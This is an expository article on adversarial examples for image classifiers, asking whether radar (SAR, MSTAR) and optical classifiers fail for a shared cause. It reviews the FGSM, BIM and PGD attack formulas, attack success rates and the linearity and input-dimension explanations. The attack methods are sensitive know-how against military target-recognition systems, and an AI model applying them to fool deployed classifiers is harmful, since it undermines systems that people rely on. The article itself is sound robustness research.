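# Adversarial examples in radar and optical images: is there a shared cause?

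## Adversarial examples, radar images and what a shared cause would mean

An adversarial example is an input to which someone has deliberately made a small change so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, while a person would still give it the original label. In the best-known cases, a change to a photograph too faint to notice makes a neural network give an unrelated label to an object it had recognised correctly. Researchers have since found the same weakness in networks that classify synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images, which a computer builds from microwave echoes recorded by a moving antenna.

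Cameras and radars have little physics in common, so it is unclear whether the shared failure has one cause or whether different weaknesses happen to produce the same symptom.

### The discovery

Attacks on classifiers are older than deep learning. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) traces them to 2004, when researchers got spam past linear filters by editing the e-mails. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) was the first to show how small the change could be. The paper, posted in December 2013 and published in 2014, also introduced the term "adversarial examples". For an image and a chosen wrong label, Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change that would make the network give that label, while keeping every pixel within its legal range. They found a change that worked for every image they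 tried, on every network they studied.

Random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes, even when the noise is much larger, because the direction of a change matters far more than its size. Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1. The digits became hardly readable, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth of that size reduced its accuracy to zero.

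Their other finding, which bears more closely on causes, was that digits altered to fool one network also fooled a smaller network 20.3% of the time. Stronger random noise never fooled that second network. Some altered digits also fooled networks trained on entirely different images. An accident of one training run could not explain these results. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples sit in rare "pockets" of the input space that random sampling almost never hits. A year later, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) instead attributed them to the nearly linear behaviour of networks. Researchers still disagree about the cause.

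### The formal definition

Let f be a classifier, x an input that f correctly labels y, and δ (delta) the change. Then x + δ is an adversarial example if

f(x + δ) ≠ y and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The number ε (epsilon) is the perturbation budget, the largest change allowed. The double bars stand for a norm, a way of measuring size. Serban and colleagues list the three in common use. The 0-norm counts how many pixels changed. The 2-norm is Euclidean distance, which stays small when many pixels each change a little. The infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel and doesn't limit how many pixels change. Under an infinity-norm budget of 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, an attacker may shift every pixel by up to 8 grey levels. Peng, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR*, apply this definition unchanged to radar ("ATR" is automatic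 target recognition).

The budget ε stands in for the requirement that a person would still give the original label, which the formula does not include. This works tolerably well for photographs. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) kept most of its experiments to budgets of 16 or less out of 255, because people perceive changes of that size as slight noise, if they perceive them at all. The substitution is harder to justify for radar images. According to *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026), only a trained and experienced eye can pick out the subtle differences between SAR images of targets. In radar studies, then, the claim that a person would still give the original label often means little more than that the change stayed within ε.

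### Computing the perturbation

An attacker needs a direction in which the classifier's error grows quickly. The loss function used in training, J(θ, x, y), measures how badly a network with parameters θ does on input x with true label y. Training adjusts θ to lower this loss, whereas an attacker holds θ fixed and adjusts x to raise it.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does this in a single step:

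x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel brightens. FGSM keeps only the sign of each rate, raising the pixel by ε if the sign is positive and lowering it by ε if it is negative. Every pixel therefore changes by the maximum allowed, and the attack needs only one backward pass through the network. If the loss is linear in the pixels, this is the best possible step, which is where the linearity explanation starts. In the paper's demonstration, an ε of 0.007, equal to the smallest step in an 8-bit image, was enough to change the label that GoogLeNet, a photograph classifier, gave to a picture.

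Real loss functions curve, so one long step can miss. The basic iterative method (BIM) of Kurakin and colleagues takes many short ones:

x₀ = x, xₜ₊₁ = Clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y)) ).

Here α is the step size, and Clip resets any pixel value that is more than ε from its original value, or outside the range 0 to 255, to the nearest permitted value. Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel by one grey level per step and recomputed the gradient each time.

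Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the version that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard. The update has the same form:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y)) ).

The symbol Π denotes projection, which moves the image to the nearest point within the allowed set of changes. For an infinity-norm budget, this is the same as clipping. The practical difference is that PGD starts at a random point within the budget, and the attacker can run it repeatedly from different points. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better.

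Their definition of a robust network follows from the same idea. Training should choose θ to minimise the average, over the data, of the worst loss that any permitted δ can cause:

min over θ of E[ max over permitted δ of J(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximum is the attack. The outer minimum is the defence, and researchers call this procedure adversarial training.

### What the attacker knows and how researchers keep score

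All three formulas need the gradient, which an attacker can compute only with the network's parameters. An attack that uses them is called a white-box attack. An attacker without the parameters can query the victim model and work from its outputs, or can train a substitute model, called a surrogate, and compute the perturbation on that, hoping that it also works on the victim. If it does, the attack is said to transfer. Peng and colleagues consider the white-box setting unrealistic for military radar, since the owner of a target-recognition system will guard both the model and its training images. This objection matters less for a study of causes, because white-box attacks measure the weakness directly, while a transfer attack may fail only because the surrogate was a poor copy.

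Two numbers summarise an attack. The attack success rate, which some papers call the fooling rate, is the share of attacked inputs that the model misclassifies. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. It is an upper limit, because a better attack may lower it. One of the networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attack and 64% against transferred ones. Testing only transferred attacks would have considerably overestimated the network's robustness.

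Papers do not always define success rates the same way. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) distinguishes a candidate adversarial image, which is whatever the attack produces, from one that the network actually misclassifies, and normally counts only cases where the network classified the clean image correctly. If a study instead counts every error after the attack, a photograph classifier that errs on 20% of clean images has a "success rate" of 20% before any attack, while a radar classifier that errs on 1% starts at 1%. The number of classes also matters. On ImageNet, the large photograph collection used in most of this work, an untargeted attack (one that accepts any wrong label) may only change the label from one breed of sled dog to another, as Kurakin and colleagues point out. A radar benchmark with ten vehicles has fewer such similar classes.

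### How a radar image differs from a photograph

A camera records light from the sun or a lamp, while SAR is active and supplies its own signal. An aircraft or satellite sends microwave pulses to one side of its path and records the echoes. The resolution of a radar depends on the ratio of its wavelength to its antenna length. NASA's *What is Synthetic Aperture Radar?* gives the example of a satellite working at a wavelength of 5 cm, which would need an antenna about 4,250 m long to resolve 10 m on the ground. Engineers instead combine the echoes that a short antenna records at many points along its path. This simulates the long antenna, which is why the aperture is called synthetic.

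The delay of an echo gives a point's distance from the radar. Resolution in that direction is c/2B, where c is the speed of light and B is the bandwidth of the pulse, so a resolution of 0.3 m requires a bandwidth of roughly 500 MHz. Position along the flight path comes from phase, the stage of the wave's cycle at which the echo arrives. As the radar passes a point, the distance r between them shrinks and then grows, and the phase changes with it as −4πr/λ, where λ is the wavelength. At a wavelength of 3 cm, a change in distance of 1.5 cm takes the phase through a full cycle. Each point on the ground leaves its own phase history in the data. The data show nothing recognisable until the processor compares the recorded echoes with the history expected for each position and gathers the matching energy into one pixel.

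Each pixel of the finished image is a complex number, with an amplitude (the strength of the echo) and a phase. Classifiers commonly drop the phase and keep a greyscale picture of the amplitude. This picture resembles a photograph, but its brightness shows how strongly each part of the scene returns the radar pulse. Smooth surfaces appear black because they reflect the pulse away from the radar, as NASA notes in its advice on reading such images. Rough surfaces appear brighter. Metal plates that meet at a corner send the pulse straight back, so a vehicle appears as a handful of bright scattering points with no continuous outline. The Alaska Satellite Facility's *Common questions and answers about Synthetic Aperture Radar* adds that an object much smaller than the resolution can still appear as a bright point if it lines up with the radar's line of sight. The vehicle also casts a shadow on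 the ground behind it, where the pulse did not reach. The surrounding grass and soil return echoes too, which radar engineers call clutter.

Speckle is a strong grain in radar images that has no close counterpart in everyday photography. One resolution cell of grass contains many small reflectors at slightly different distances, and their echoes add up in some cells and cancel in others. In an image without averaging, the intensity over a uniform field follows an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. Speckle grows with the signal, so a more powerful transmitter does not make the image less grainy. NASA notes that a second pass under identical conditions would reproduce the speckle, so it is not random noise in the usual sense. A classifier can therefore learn speckle patterns if the training and test conditions are close enough.

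### MSTAR

Most radar results rest on MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a dataset whose training and test images were taken under very similar conditions. The US Air Force Research Laboratory and the defence research agency DARPA produced it in the 1990s. An airborne radar with a wavelength of about 3 cm and a resolution of 0.3 m imaged ten types of vehicle, including T-62 and T-72 tanks, armoured personnel carriers, a truck and a bulldozer. The standard experiment trains on 3,671 images taken at a depression angle of 17° (the angle at which the radar looks down) and tests on 3,203 taken at 15°. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) reports that the dataset has images at almost every degree of the compass and three variants each of the T-72 and the BMP-2, an infantry fighting vehicle. Some studies keep only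 one variant of each, so totals differ from paper to paper. In *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025), for instance, the T-72 has 232 training and 196 test images.

Two degrees is a small difference. The vehicles sit at the centre of each image, and most of the public images come from the same grassy site, as Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *ATRNet-STAR*. They put current accuracy on MSTAR near 99% and found that more than half of studies in radar target recognition still use it. High accuracy on this dataset does not show that a network has learned the shape of a vehicle. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blanked out the central 96 × 96 pixels of every 128 × 128 image, which removed the vehicle and left a thin frame of clutter. A network trained on these frames still identified the right vehicle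 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

### Three hypotheses

In *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2020) reviewed several candidate causes: "pockets", the linearity of models, features that predict the label but break under small changes, and decision boundaries that lie too close to the data. These candidates matter for radar mainly because of the pattern they would produce across sensors, and three patterns are possible.

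One view is that something common to all trained classifiers makes them fragile, whatever the sensor. Serban and colleagues lean towards this view, taking the transfer of adversarial examples between different learning algorithms as a sign that the sensitivity is universal. If they are right, radar and optical classifiers with the same architecture, image size and clean accuracy should be fooled by perturbations of similar size, and masking the clutter in radar images should make little difference. A remedy that works on photographs by removing the cause should also work about as well on radar images. Adversarial training is a poor test of this because it trains the network on attacked images and could help whatever the cause.

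Radar and optical classifiers may be easy to fool for different reasons. On the radar side, the obvious candidate is the background clutter in MSTAR images. A network that identifies a tank partly by the texture of the grass around it may be easy to fool for that reason, which need not apply to a photograph classifier. If the causes are separate, masking the clutter should make radar classifiers markedly harder to fool. Any similarity between attack success rates on radar and optical images would be a coincidence, and it should disappear when researchers change the radar's wavelength, the scene or the resolution.

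One possibility is that the same mechanism causes adversarial examples in all domains, but some property of the dataset determines how much harm it does. That property might be the number of independent directions in which real images vary, or how alike two images with different labels can be. Experiments by Li and colleagues loosely support this. They concluded that geometric factors are the more direct causes and that statistical ones magnify the effect, although they used small optical images and a weak attack. If the explanation is right, plotting vulnerability against the property for many datasets should place radar and optical datasets on the same curve. Two separate curves would mean that the sensor has an effect of its own.

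Plotting a curve takes more than one data point, and there are few from radar because the literature relies so heavily on one dataset, MSTAR. If MSTAR classifiers turn out to be more fragile than photograph classifiers, the second and third hypotheses can each explain the difference.

### The same networks on both kinds of image

Peng and colleagues report that early studies found radar classifiers about as vulnerable as optical ones to white-box attacks. This doesn't necessarily support a single cause, because the similarity may come from shared network design rather than anything about radar or light. The same paper notes that radar researchers often use networks designed for photographs, such as ResNet and VGG, unchanged. Both radar and optical classifiers take a grid of pixels as input, and they are usually trained the same way. Shaya's main network even began with weights learned from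 photographs, with the grey radar image copied into the three colour channels.

The grid also doesn't show that the same ε can mean different things in different studies. Shaya's MSTAR images use the logarithm of the amplitude, so equal steps in pixel value are equal ratios of echo strength. If the scale spans 40 decibels, a budget of 8/255 lets an attacker change the amplitude of every pixel by about 16%. On a linear scale, the same budget is about 3% of the brightest value. That is a trivial change to a strong scattering point, but it can be many times the original value of a pixel in the shadow. Two radar studies with the same ε may therefore have allowed quite different attacks, and both may differ from what that ε allows on a photograph.

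Some radar researchers build networks that take the complex-valued data, including phase. Researchers could train such a network and an ordinary amplitude classifier on the same vehicles, then attack both with changes of equal physical energy. This would help separate the effect of the sensor from the effect of the pixel grid borrowed from optical imaging.

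## How often radar and optical classifiers are fooled

Two papers from 2021 measured how often attacks succeed on radar classifiers, and one of them ran the same attacks on optical images. Their results don't cover the newer network designs that have since come into use. Researchers still disagree about whether radar or optical classifiers are easier to fool.

### The 2021 measurements

In *Adversarial Examples for CNN-Based SAR Image Classification*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2021) tested two white-box attacks on six convolutional networks, using two SAR datasets, including MSTAR. The attacks had a budget of ε = 0.01, which lets each pixel change by about two and a half grey levels out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. They succeeded 86.85% of the time on average, with individual results ranging from 68.25% to 99.96%. The hardest network to fool was VGG16, which stacks its layers plainly,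 and the easiest was DenseNet121, in which layers also receive the outputs of earlier layers.

Attack success rates differed by more than 30 percentage points within one sensor, so a radar study and an optical study that use different networks could easily differ by that much for reasons unrelated to radar.

Chen and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of Adversarial Examples on Remote Sensing Image Scene Classification*, avoided this problem by training the same eight networks on six datasets of optical and SAR images. Fooling rates exceeded 98% in all 48 combinations of network and dataset. According to notes on the paper at the Chinese developer site CSDN, three datasets hold overhead photographs in 21 to 45 classes, and a fourth holds satellite images with 13 spectral bands. The two radar datasets are MSTAR and a set of Sentinel-1 satellite images in 49 classes. The four attacks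 were FGSM, BIM, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack.

Fooling rates above 98% everywhere show that both radar and optical classifiers are vulnerable, but not which are more vulnerable. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner search for the smallest change that alters the label, so they nearly always find one if its size isn't limited. For such attacks, the useful measurement is the size of the change. Chen and colleagues measured this using the 2-norm and compared it with how much feature information each dataset contains.

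The conclusion from that comparison is unclear. According to the abstract, the problem is less serious for optical datasets with richer features, but the conclusions quoted on CSDN attribute the small size of adversarial changes in optical images to the richness of those images. These statements seem to conflict, because a smaller change normally means a more fragile classifier. For the SAR datasets, the notes list both positive and negative correlations. Feature richness therefore doesn't give a simple rule for both sensors.

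The abstract also gives an average fooling rate of 76.01% for SAR images, which seems inconsistent with the 98%. The 48 combinations included the SAR datasets, so an average over the direct attacks on them could not be as low as 76%. The lower figure most likely measures transfer from one network to another, since the sentence after it in the quoted conclusions concerns the threat to "other classification models". In a 2022 review, *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing*, Xu, Bai and colleagues also report that Chen and colleagues found more transfer between networks on SAR images than on optical ones. Comparing 76% for radar with 98% for optical images would therefore mix two kinds of attack and make radar look safer than it is.

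Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested a wider range of attacks in *Adversarial robustness evaluation of multiple-source remote sensing image recognition based on deep neural networks*. They applied seven kinds of perturbation to nine networks, using one optical and one SAR dataset. Some perturbations followed the gradient, while others distorted a network's internal features without using the labels. Average accuracy fell sharply in every case.

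### Newer networks

More recent measurements on radar include vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. In *SRAW-Attack*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained eight classifiers on MSTAR and attacked them. Two were vision transformers (ViT and Swin), one was ConvNeXt, a modernised convolutional network, and five were older convolutional designs. The paper's own attack, SRAW, warps the image instead of adding a pattern to it. It shifts a grid of nine control points laid over the image, with a tighter limit on the central point, where the vehicle sits.

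| Network | Accuracy before attack (%) | FGSM success (%) | PGD success (%) | SRAW success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 99.65 | 60.89 | 66.03 | 71.18 |
| VGG | 98.16 | 79.11 | 78.06 | 81.19 |
| ResNet | 98.26 | 64.51 | 79.13 | 81.73 |
| ResNeXt | 96.22 | 83.48 | 81.87 | 85.61 |
| PyramidNet | 97.16 | 58.83 | 66.22 | 72.03 |
| ViT | 98.06 | 71.76 | 72.28 | 80.65 |
| ConvNeXt | 99.40 | 65.43 | 60.27 | 70.59 |
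| Swin | 98.51 | 73.97 | 79.70 | 85.94 |
| Average | | 69.75 | 72.95 | 78.62 |

The transformers are no safer than the older networks. PGD fools ViT on 72% of images and Swin on 80%, compared with 66% to 82% for the five older networks. ConvNeXt resists PGD best, but PGD still fools it on three images in five.

All these rates are lower than the 2021 rates, and the counting method does not obviously explain the gap. Zhang and colleagues count only images that the network classified correctly before the attack. *SAIPAS* (2025), a study of simulated physical attacks on radar classifiers, defines the fooling rate the same way but then averages over classes, so a vehicle with few images counts as much as one with many.

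FGSM succeeded less often for Zhang and colleagues than for Li, Huang and colleagues, and a smaller perturbation does not explain the difference either. Zhang and colleagues report a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 31.24 dB for their FGSM images, which corresponds to a typical change of about 7 grey levels per pixel. That is nearly three times the budget of Li, Huang and colleagues, again assuming pixel values from 0 to 1. Differences in image scaling, training or attack settings must have outweighed the size of the change.

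The attacks may also not have run at full strength. PGD should do at least as well as a single FGSM step with the same budget, but on VGG, ResNeXt and ConvNeXt it did worse. These networks are probably more vulnerable than the table suggests.

The ranking of networks also changed. DenseNet was the most fragile design in 2021 but is among the more resistant here, while VGG went from the most resistant to one of the easiest to fool with FGSM. The network versions may differ, but a reversal this large suggests that neither ranking describes a fixed property of the architecture.

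Zhang and colleagues also tested defences on ResNet. Adversarial training reduced PGD's success rate from 79% to 48%, and JPEG compression reduced it to 46%. Compression discards fine detail, so PGD's changes to these images probably consisted partly of fine detail. An attacker who allowed for the compression might succeed more often. Compression weakened the warping attack much less, and that attack still succeeded 79% of the time.

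Two papers from 2025 add to the evidence that newer and larger networks remain vulnerable. *MAS-PD* (2025) tested transferred attacks on transformers trained on MSTAR. Its method succeeded 68.82% of the time on average, compared with at most 50% for four older methods. *Analyzing the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep SAR Classification Models* (2025) tested six white-box attacks on five convolutional networks, from a radar-specific one with 0.39 million parameters to ResNet101 with 42.5 million. Using MSTAR and the ship dataset OpenSARShip, it found large differences in robustness between the designs.

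### Errors concentrate in a few classes

Untargeted attacks produce some wrong labels much more often than others, a pattern researchers call attack selectivity. *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (2022) reports that most attacked images of the D7 bulldozer in MSTAR are classified as a ZIL-131 truck, a ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun or a T-62 tank, whichever attack and network the researchers use. Each of the ten vehicles is mainly mistaken for two to five others. If attacks often cause one vehicle to be mistaken for another, they tend to cause the reverse mistake too.

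Chen and colleagues found that in both their optical and SAR datasets, the network and the attack had little effect on which wrong classes appeared, which suggests that the data largely determine them. *Adversarial Example in Remote Sensing Image Recognition* (2019) had already found that errors on optical images were selective, with the wrong label usually being a class with similar features inside the network.

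Wrong labels are more concentrated with universal perturbations, where the attacker adds a single fixed pattern to every image. *Universal adversarial perturbation for remote sensing images* (2022) tested this on optical images in 38 classes. With the pattern added, VGG19 assigned over 88% of the validation images to just three classes. In MSTAR, a bulldozer and a tank have different typical wrong labels, whereas a universal pattern sends images of many different scenes to the same few labels. The pattern itself seems to act as evidence for those classes.

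Li, Huang and colleagues tried to predict the wrong label from the distance between an image and the decision boundary, the surface in input space where the network's answer changes. The real boundary curves, so the calculation uses a straight approximation. Let f_y(x) be the network's score for the true class y and f_k(x) its score for another class k. The linearised distance to the boundary with k is

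d_k(x) = ( f_y(x) − f_k(x) ) / ‖∇f_y(x) − ∇f_k(x)‖.

The numerator is the lead of the true class over class k. The denominator is the fastest rate at which a change to the image can reduce that lead. Their ratio is the distance to class k, meaning the size of change needed to make the two scores equal if the rate stays constant. The attack should push the image into the class with the smallest distance. DeepFool also assumes constant rates when it chooses its direction, and moves the image towards the boundary that is nearest under that assumption.

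The prediction was right for 81.84% of the adversarial examples from MSTAR and 68.60% of those from the other dataset. A random guess among the nine wrong vehicles would be right 11% of the time. Because errors concentrate in a few classes, always guessing the most common wrong label for each vehicle would be right much more often. Predictions based on the distance would have to be more accurate than this simpler rule to show that the distance captures something about individual images.

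The attack method also partly explains this result. A gradient attack on the usual training loss pushes hardest towards the wrong classes to which the network already assigns the most probability, and these will often be the classes with the nearest boundaries. The agreement therefore shows that the linear approximation remains fairly good over a change of ε = 0.01, but it gives less support to the idea that linearity makes the network fragile.

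Attacks favour some classes over others in both radar and optical images. A common mechanism would produce this selectivity, but so would similarity between classes, since a network under no attack also tends to confuse vehicles that look alike. Comparing a network's ordinary errors with its errors under attack would help separate the two explanations. If the wrong labels match, we can learn little from selectivity about adversarial examples in particular. Selectivity has practical uses whatever its cause. Xu and colleagues describe a detector that sets a separate confidence threshold for each class to account for it. *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* proposes using attacks to find out which vehicles resemble each other on radar, since a non-expert can't easily see this in the images.

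### Which sensor is more fragile

Li, Huang and colleagues concluded that optical classifiers are more fragile than radar classifiers. Their success rates for the six networks come only from radar data, so they can't show which type is more fragile. Their tests with copied colour channels and cropped images are more relevant to the comparison because they separate the effect of the sensor from that of the number of input values.

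Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, take the opposite view, writing that radar classifiers are more sensitive because SAR images are noisy and have low contrast. They make this claim as background in a paper about running robust networks on small, efficient chips, and they offer no optical measurement alongside it.

Noise is a weak reason to expect radar classifiers to be fooled more often than optical ones. Szegedy and colleagues showed with handwritten digits that a network can withstand strong random noise and still fail under a far smaller adversarial change. A network trained on speckled images also has to learn to ignore much random variation, which might even make it harder to fool.

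Low contrast is a better reason. If two vehicles differ by only a few grey levels, an attack budget of 8 grey levels may cover the difference. But this depends on the method used to convert the radar data into pixels. Doubling the contrast doubles the difference between the vehicles but leaves the budget at 8. The classifier may then look less fragile, even though the images contain no new information.

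Xu and colleagues also consider SAR classifiers easier to attack, because Chen and colleagues found higher transfer between them. But transfer depends on how similarly two networks respond to a perturbation and on how fragile each one is. Networks trained on MSTAR may have learned similar cues from its very uniform images, which would raise transfer even if they were no more fragile than optical networks.

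Zhang and colleagues seem to disagree with both papers. They argue that SAR images contain sparse information, so an effective attack often needs a more visible change than it would on a photograph. They link this to the way radar classifiers rely on background clutter. Their image-quality scores support the claim about visibility. One score, structural similarity, compares local patterns of brightness and equals 1 for identical images. FGSM reduced it to 0.46 with a typical change of only 7 grey levels. Much of a SAR image is dark and nearly uniform, so it has little texture to hide the added pattern.

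However, how easily a person notices a change depends on the image and on human vision, and is separate from how easily the change fools a network. A radar classifier could fail under a numerically small change that an observer sees easily, while a photograph classifier could need a larger change that foliage or fabric hides. Zhang and colleagues could therefore be right about visibility even if Wickramasinghe and colleagues are right about sensitivity. Testing the claim about sensitivity requires matched networks and a fair way to equate changes on the two sensors.

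### Why equal budgets are not equal

How much an attacker can change a radar image with a given perturbation budget ε depends on whether the pixel scale is linear or logarithmic. With ε = 0.01 on a linear scale, an attacker can double or erase the amplitude of echoes from grass that are 40 dB weaker than the brightest point in the image. On a logarithmic scale that spans 40 dB, the same budget changes that amplitude by only about 5%.

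Radar studies often take their perturbation budgets from work on photographs, where the budget was meant to keep the image looking the same to a person. Wickramasinghe and colleagues train with a budget of 8/255 and justify it partly on the grounds that such changes are hard for people to see. The structural similarity scores of Zhang and colleagues suggest that a change of about this size can be quite visible on MSTAR images, in which case the budget no longer serves its original purpose.

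One alternative is to measure the change relative to the image. DeepFool's measure of robustness, which *Analyzing the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep SAR Classification Models* sets out, does this:

ρ = average over the dataset of ‖r(x)‖₂ / ‖x‖₂.

Here r(x) is the smallest change that the attack finds for image x, and a larger ρ means a more robust classifier. Multiplying every pixel and every change by the same number leaves ρ the same, so the choice of units no longer matters. For complex-valued radar data, ρ also has a physical meaning, because the square of ‖x‖₂ is proportional to the total energy in the image. If ρ is 0.1, the change typically carries about 1% of that energy.

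This solves only part of the problem. A logarithmic scale still gives a different result from a linear one. Brightening a photograph evenly also increases ‖x‖₂ without making its objects easier to tell apart, so ρ falls even if the attacker needs the same change. A mostly dark radar image has a small ‖x‖₂, so the same change gives a larger ρ. Radar could therefore appear to be the more robust sensor only because its images are dark.

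Dataset size also complicates the comparison. The standard ten-class MSTAR experiment trains on 2,747 images, not counting the extra variants of the T-72 and BMP-2, while NWPU-RESISC45, one of the optical datasets that Chen and colleagues used, has 31,500 images in 45 classes. A network trained on fewer examples may learn boundaries that pass closer to the data, whichever sensor produced them. Xu and colleagues attribute the severe vulnerability of classifiers for hyperspectral images, which record many narrow bands of light, to limited training data and the large number of input values. In their example, a perturbation with a budget of 0.04 reduced a hyperspectral classifier's overall accuracy to 35%. These images are optical, so scarce data could make radar classifiers fragile too, without any contribution from the physics of radar.

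Chen and colleagues' collection includes a small optical dataset, UC Merced, with 2,100 images in 21 classes. It is much closer in size to MSTAR than NWPU-RESISC45 is, so it would make a better comparison. The tasks would still differ, because a network has to recognise whole urban scenes in UC Merced but tell one vehicle from another in MSTAR. Optical photographs of the same ten vehicles, in equal numbers and from similar angles, would remove that difference too.

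## Local linearity and the number of input dimensions

A radar image of 128 × 128 pixels has 16,384 values that an attacker can change. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that having so many inputs, combined with the nearly linear behaviour of neural networks, is enough to produce adversarial examples. Their explanation applies equally to camera and radar images, which makes it the simplest candidate for a shared cause.

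### The argument for a linear score

Suppose a classifier chooses between two classes by computing a score,

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b,

and checking whether it is positive or negative. The weight wᵢ determines how much pixel i counts, and b is a constant. If an attacker adds δᵢ to each pixel, the score changes by w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ. Under a per-pixel budget of ε, no term can exceed ε|wᵢ|, and a term reaches that value when δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as wᵢ. The largest possible shift is therefore

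ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn,

where m is the average absolute weight. Reversing every sign gives an equally large shift downwards. The attack works if the shift is larger than the score's distance from zero.

Suppose a linear model scores an image with 16,384 pixels, every weight is 0.01 in size, and an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.01. If the attacker matches the sign of each change to the sign of its weight, the score shifts by 0.01 × 0.01 × 16,384, or about 1.64. If the signs are random, most of the terms cancel, and the typical shift is 0.01 × 0.01 × √16,384, or about 0.013. The matched change is 128 times more effective, and for an image with n pixels this factor is √n, so it grows with image size. This is a simple explanation of why networks can withstand heavy random noise and still fail under a faint adversarial change.

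The argument works well on some models that really are linear. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, which has no hidden layers, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean digits and 99% on digits perturbed by FGSM with a budget of 0.25.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough for the linear argument to apply. The most common hidden unit, the ReLU, passes on a positive input unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so it is linear on either side of zero. Designers like such units because they make networks easier to train. As evidence, Goodfellow and colleagues reported that a single FGSM step, which treats the network as linear, made a deeper network misclassify 89.4% of digits at a budget of 0.25. Training the same kind of network on random noise of that size hardly helped, leaving error rates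 of 86% to 90%, while training on FGSM images brought the rate down to 17.9%. Near-linearity also explains this difference, because random noise shifts a linear score by zero on average, so training on it does little to prepare the network for the worst case.

### How gradients grow with image size

The formula εmn makes vulnerability proportional to the number of inputs n only if the average weight m stays fixed. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) points out that engineers set smaller weights when there are more inputs. Before training, each unit's weights are random numbers whose variance is inversely proportional to its number of inputs, which keeps signals at a steady size from layer to layer. The average weight therefore shrinks as 1/√n, and the reachable shift grows as ε√n. For 16,384 inputs,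 this gives weights of about 0.008, close to the 0.01 in the example above. Doubling an image's height and width quadruples the number of pixels but only doubles the reachable shift.

In a deep network, the gradient of the loss takes the place of the weights. For a small budget, the worst change raises the loss by about

ε · ‖∇ₓJ‖₁,

where ‖∇ₓJ‖₁ is the sum of the gradient's absolute values over all pixels. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that, before training, this sum grows as √n in a wide class of ReLU networks, whether their layers are fully connected or convolutional. The number and arrangement of the layers make almost no difference. Residual networks such as ResNet fall outside the theorem, although the paper expects the same principles to apply to them.

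Since training changes the weights, the paper also tested trained networks. It enlarged the 32 × 32 photographs of CIFAR-10 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying adjacent pixels, and trained similar networks at each size. Copying adds no information, and accuracy on clean images stayed the same. The gradient sum still grew as √n, and vulnerability increased with it. A further experiment shrank real high-resolution photographs instead and found a similar dependence on size. Adversarial training weakened this dependence in both experiments. On the enlarged images, strong enough adversarial training removed it almost entirely, though accuracy began to fall at about that point. A large number of inputs therefore makes a network easy to attack only if training does not limit the growth of its gradients.

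In the same experiments, training past the point where the training loss was lowest slightly improved accuracy on test images but made the networks much less robust, because the last few points of accuracy required much larger gradients. MSTAR classifiers, with accuracies near 99%, may well have been trained this far. In the experiments, gradients were also larger on test images than on training images, by an amount that grew as √n. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that a network's gradients return to roughly their untrained size away from the examples it has learned. MSTAR's small training set should increase this difference, but the close resemblance between its training and test images should reduce it.

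### Networks with random weights

Theorists have also studied whether untrained networks have adversarial examples. For a linear score w·x with random weights and no constant term, the answer follows from geometry. In n dimensions, a random w is nearly perpendicular to any given x, so the score's typical size is only about ‖w‖‖x‖/√n. Moving x by a distance |w·x|/‖w‖ can bring the score to zero. That distance is typically about ‖x‖/√n, which for a 128 × 128 image is 1/128 of ‖x‖, or about 0.8%.

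Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved a result of the same order for random ReLU networks in which each layer is narrower than the one before, and showed that gradient descent finds the perturbation. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) proved that one step is enough for networks with two layers.

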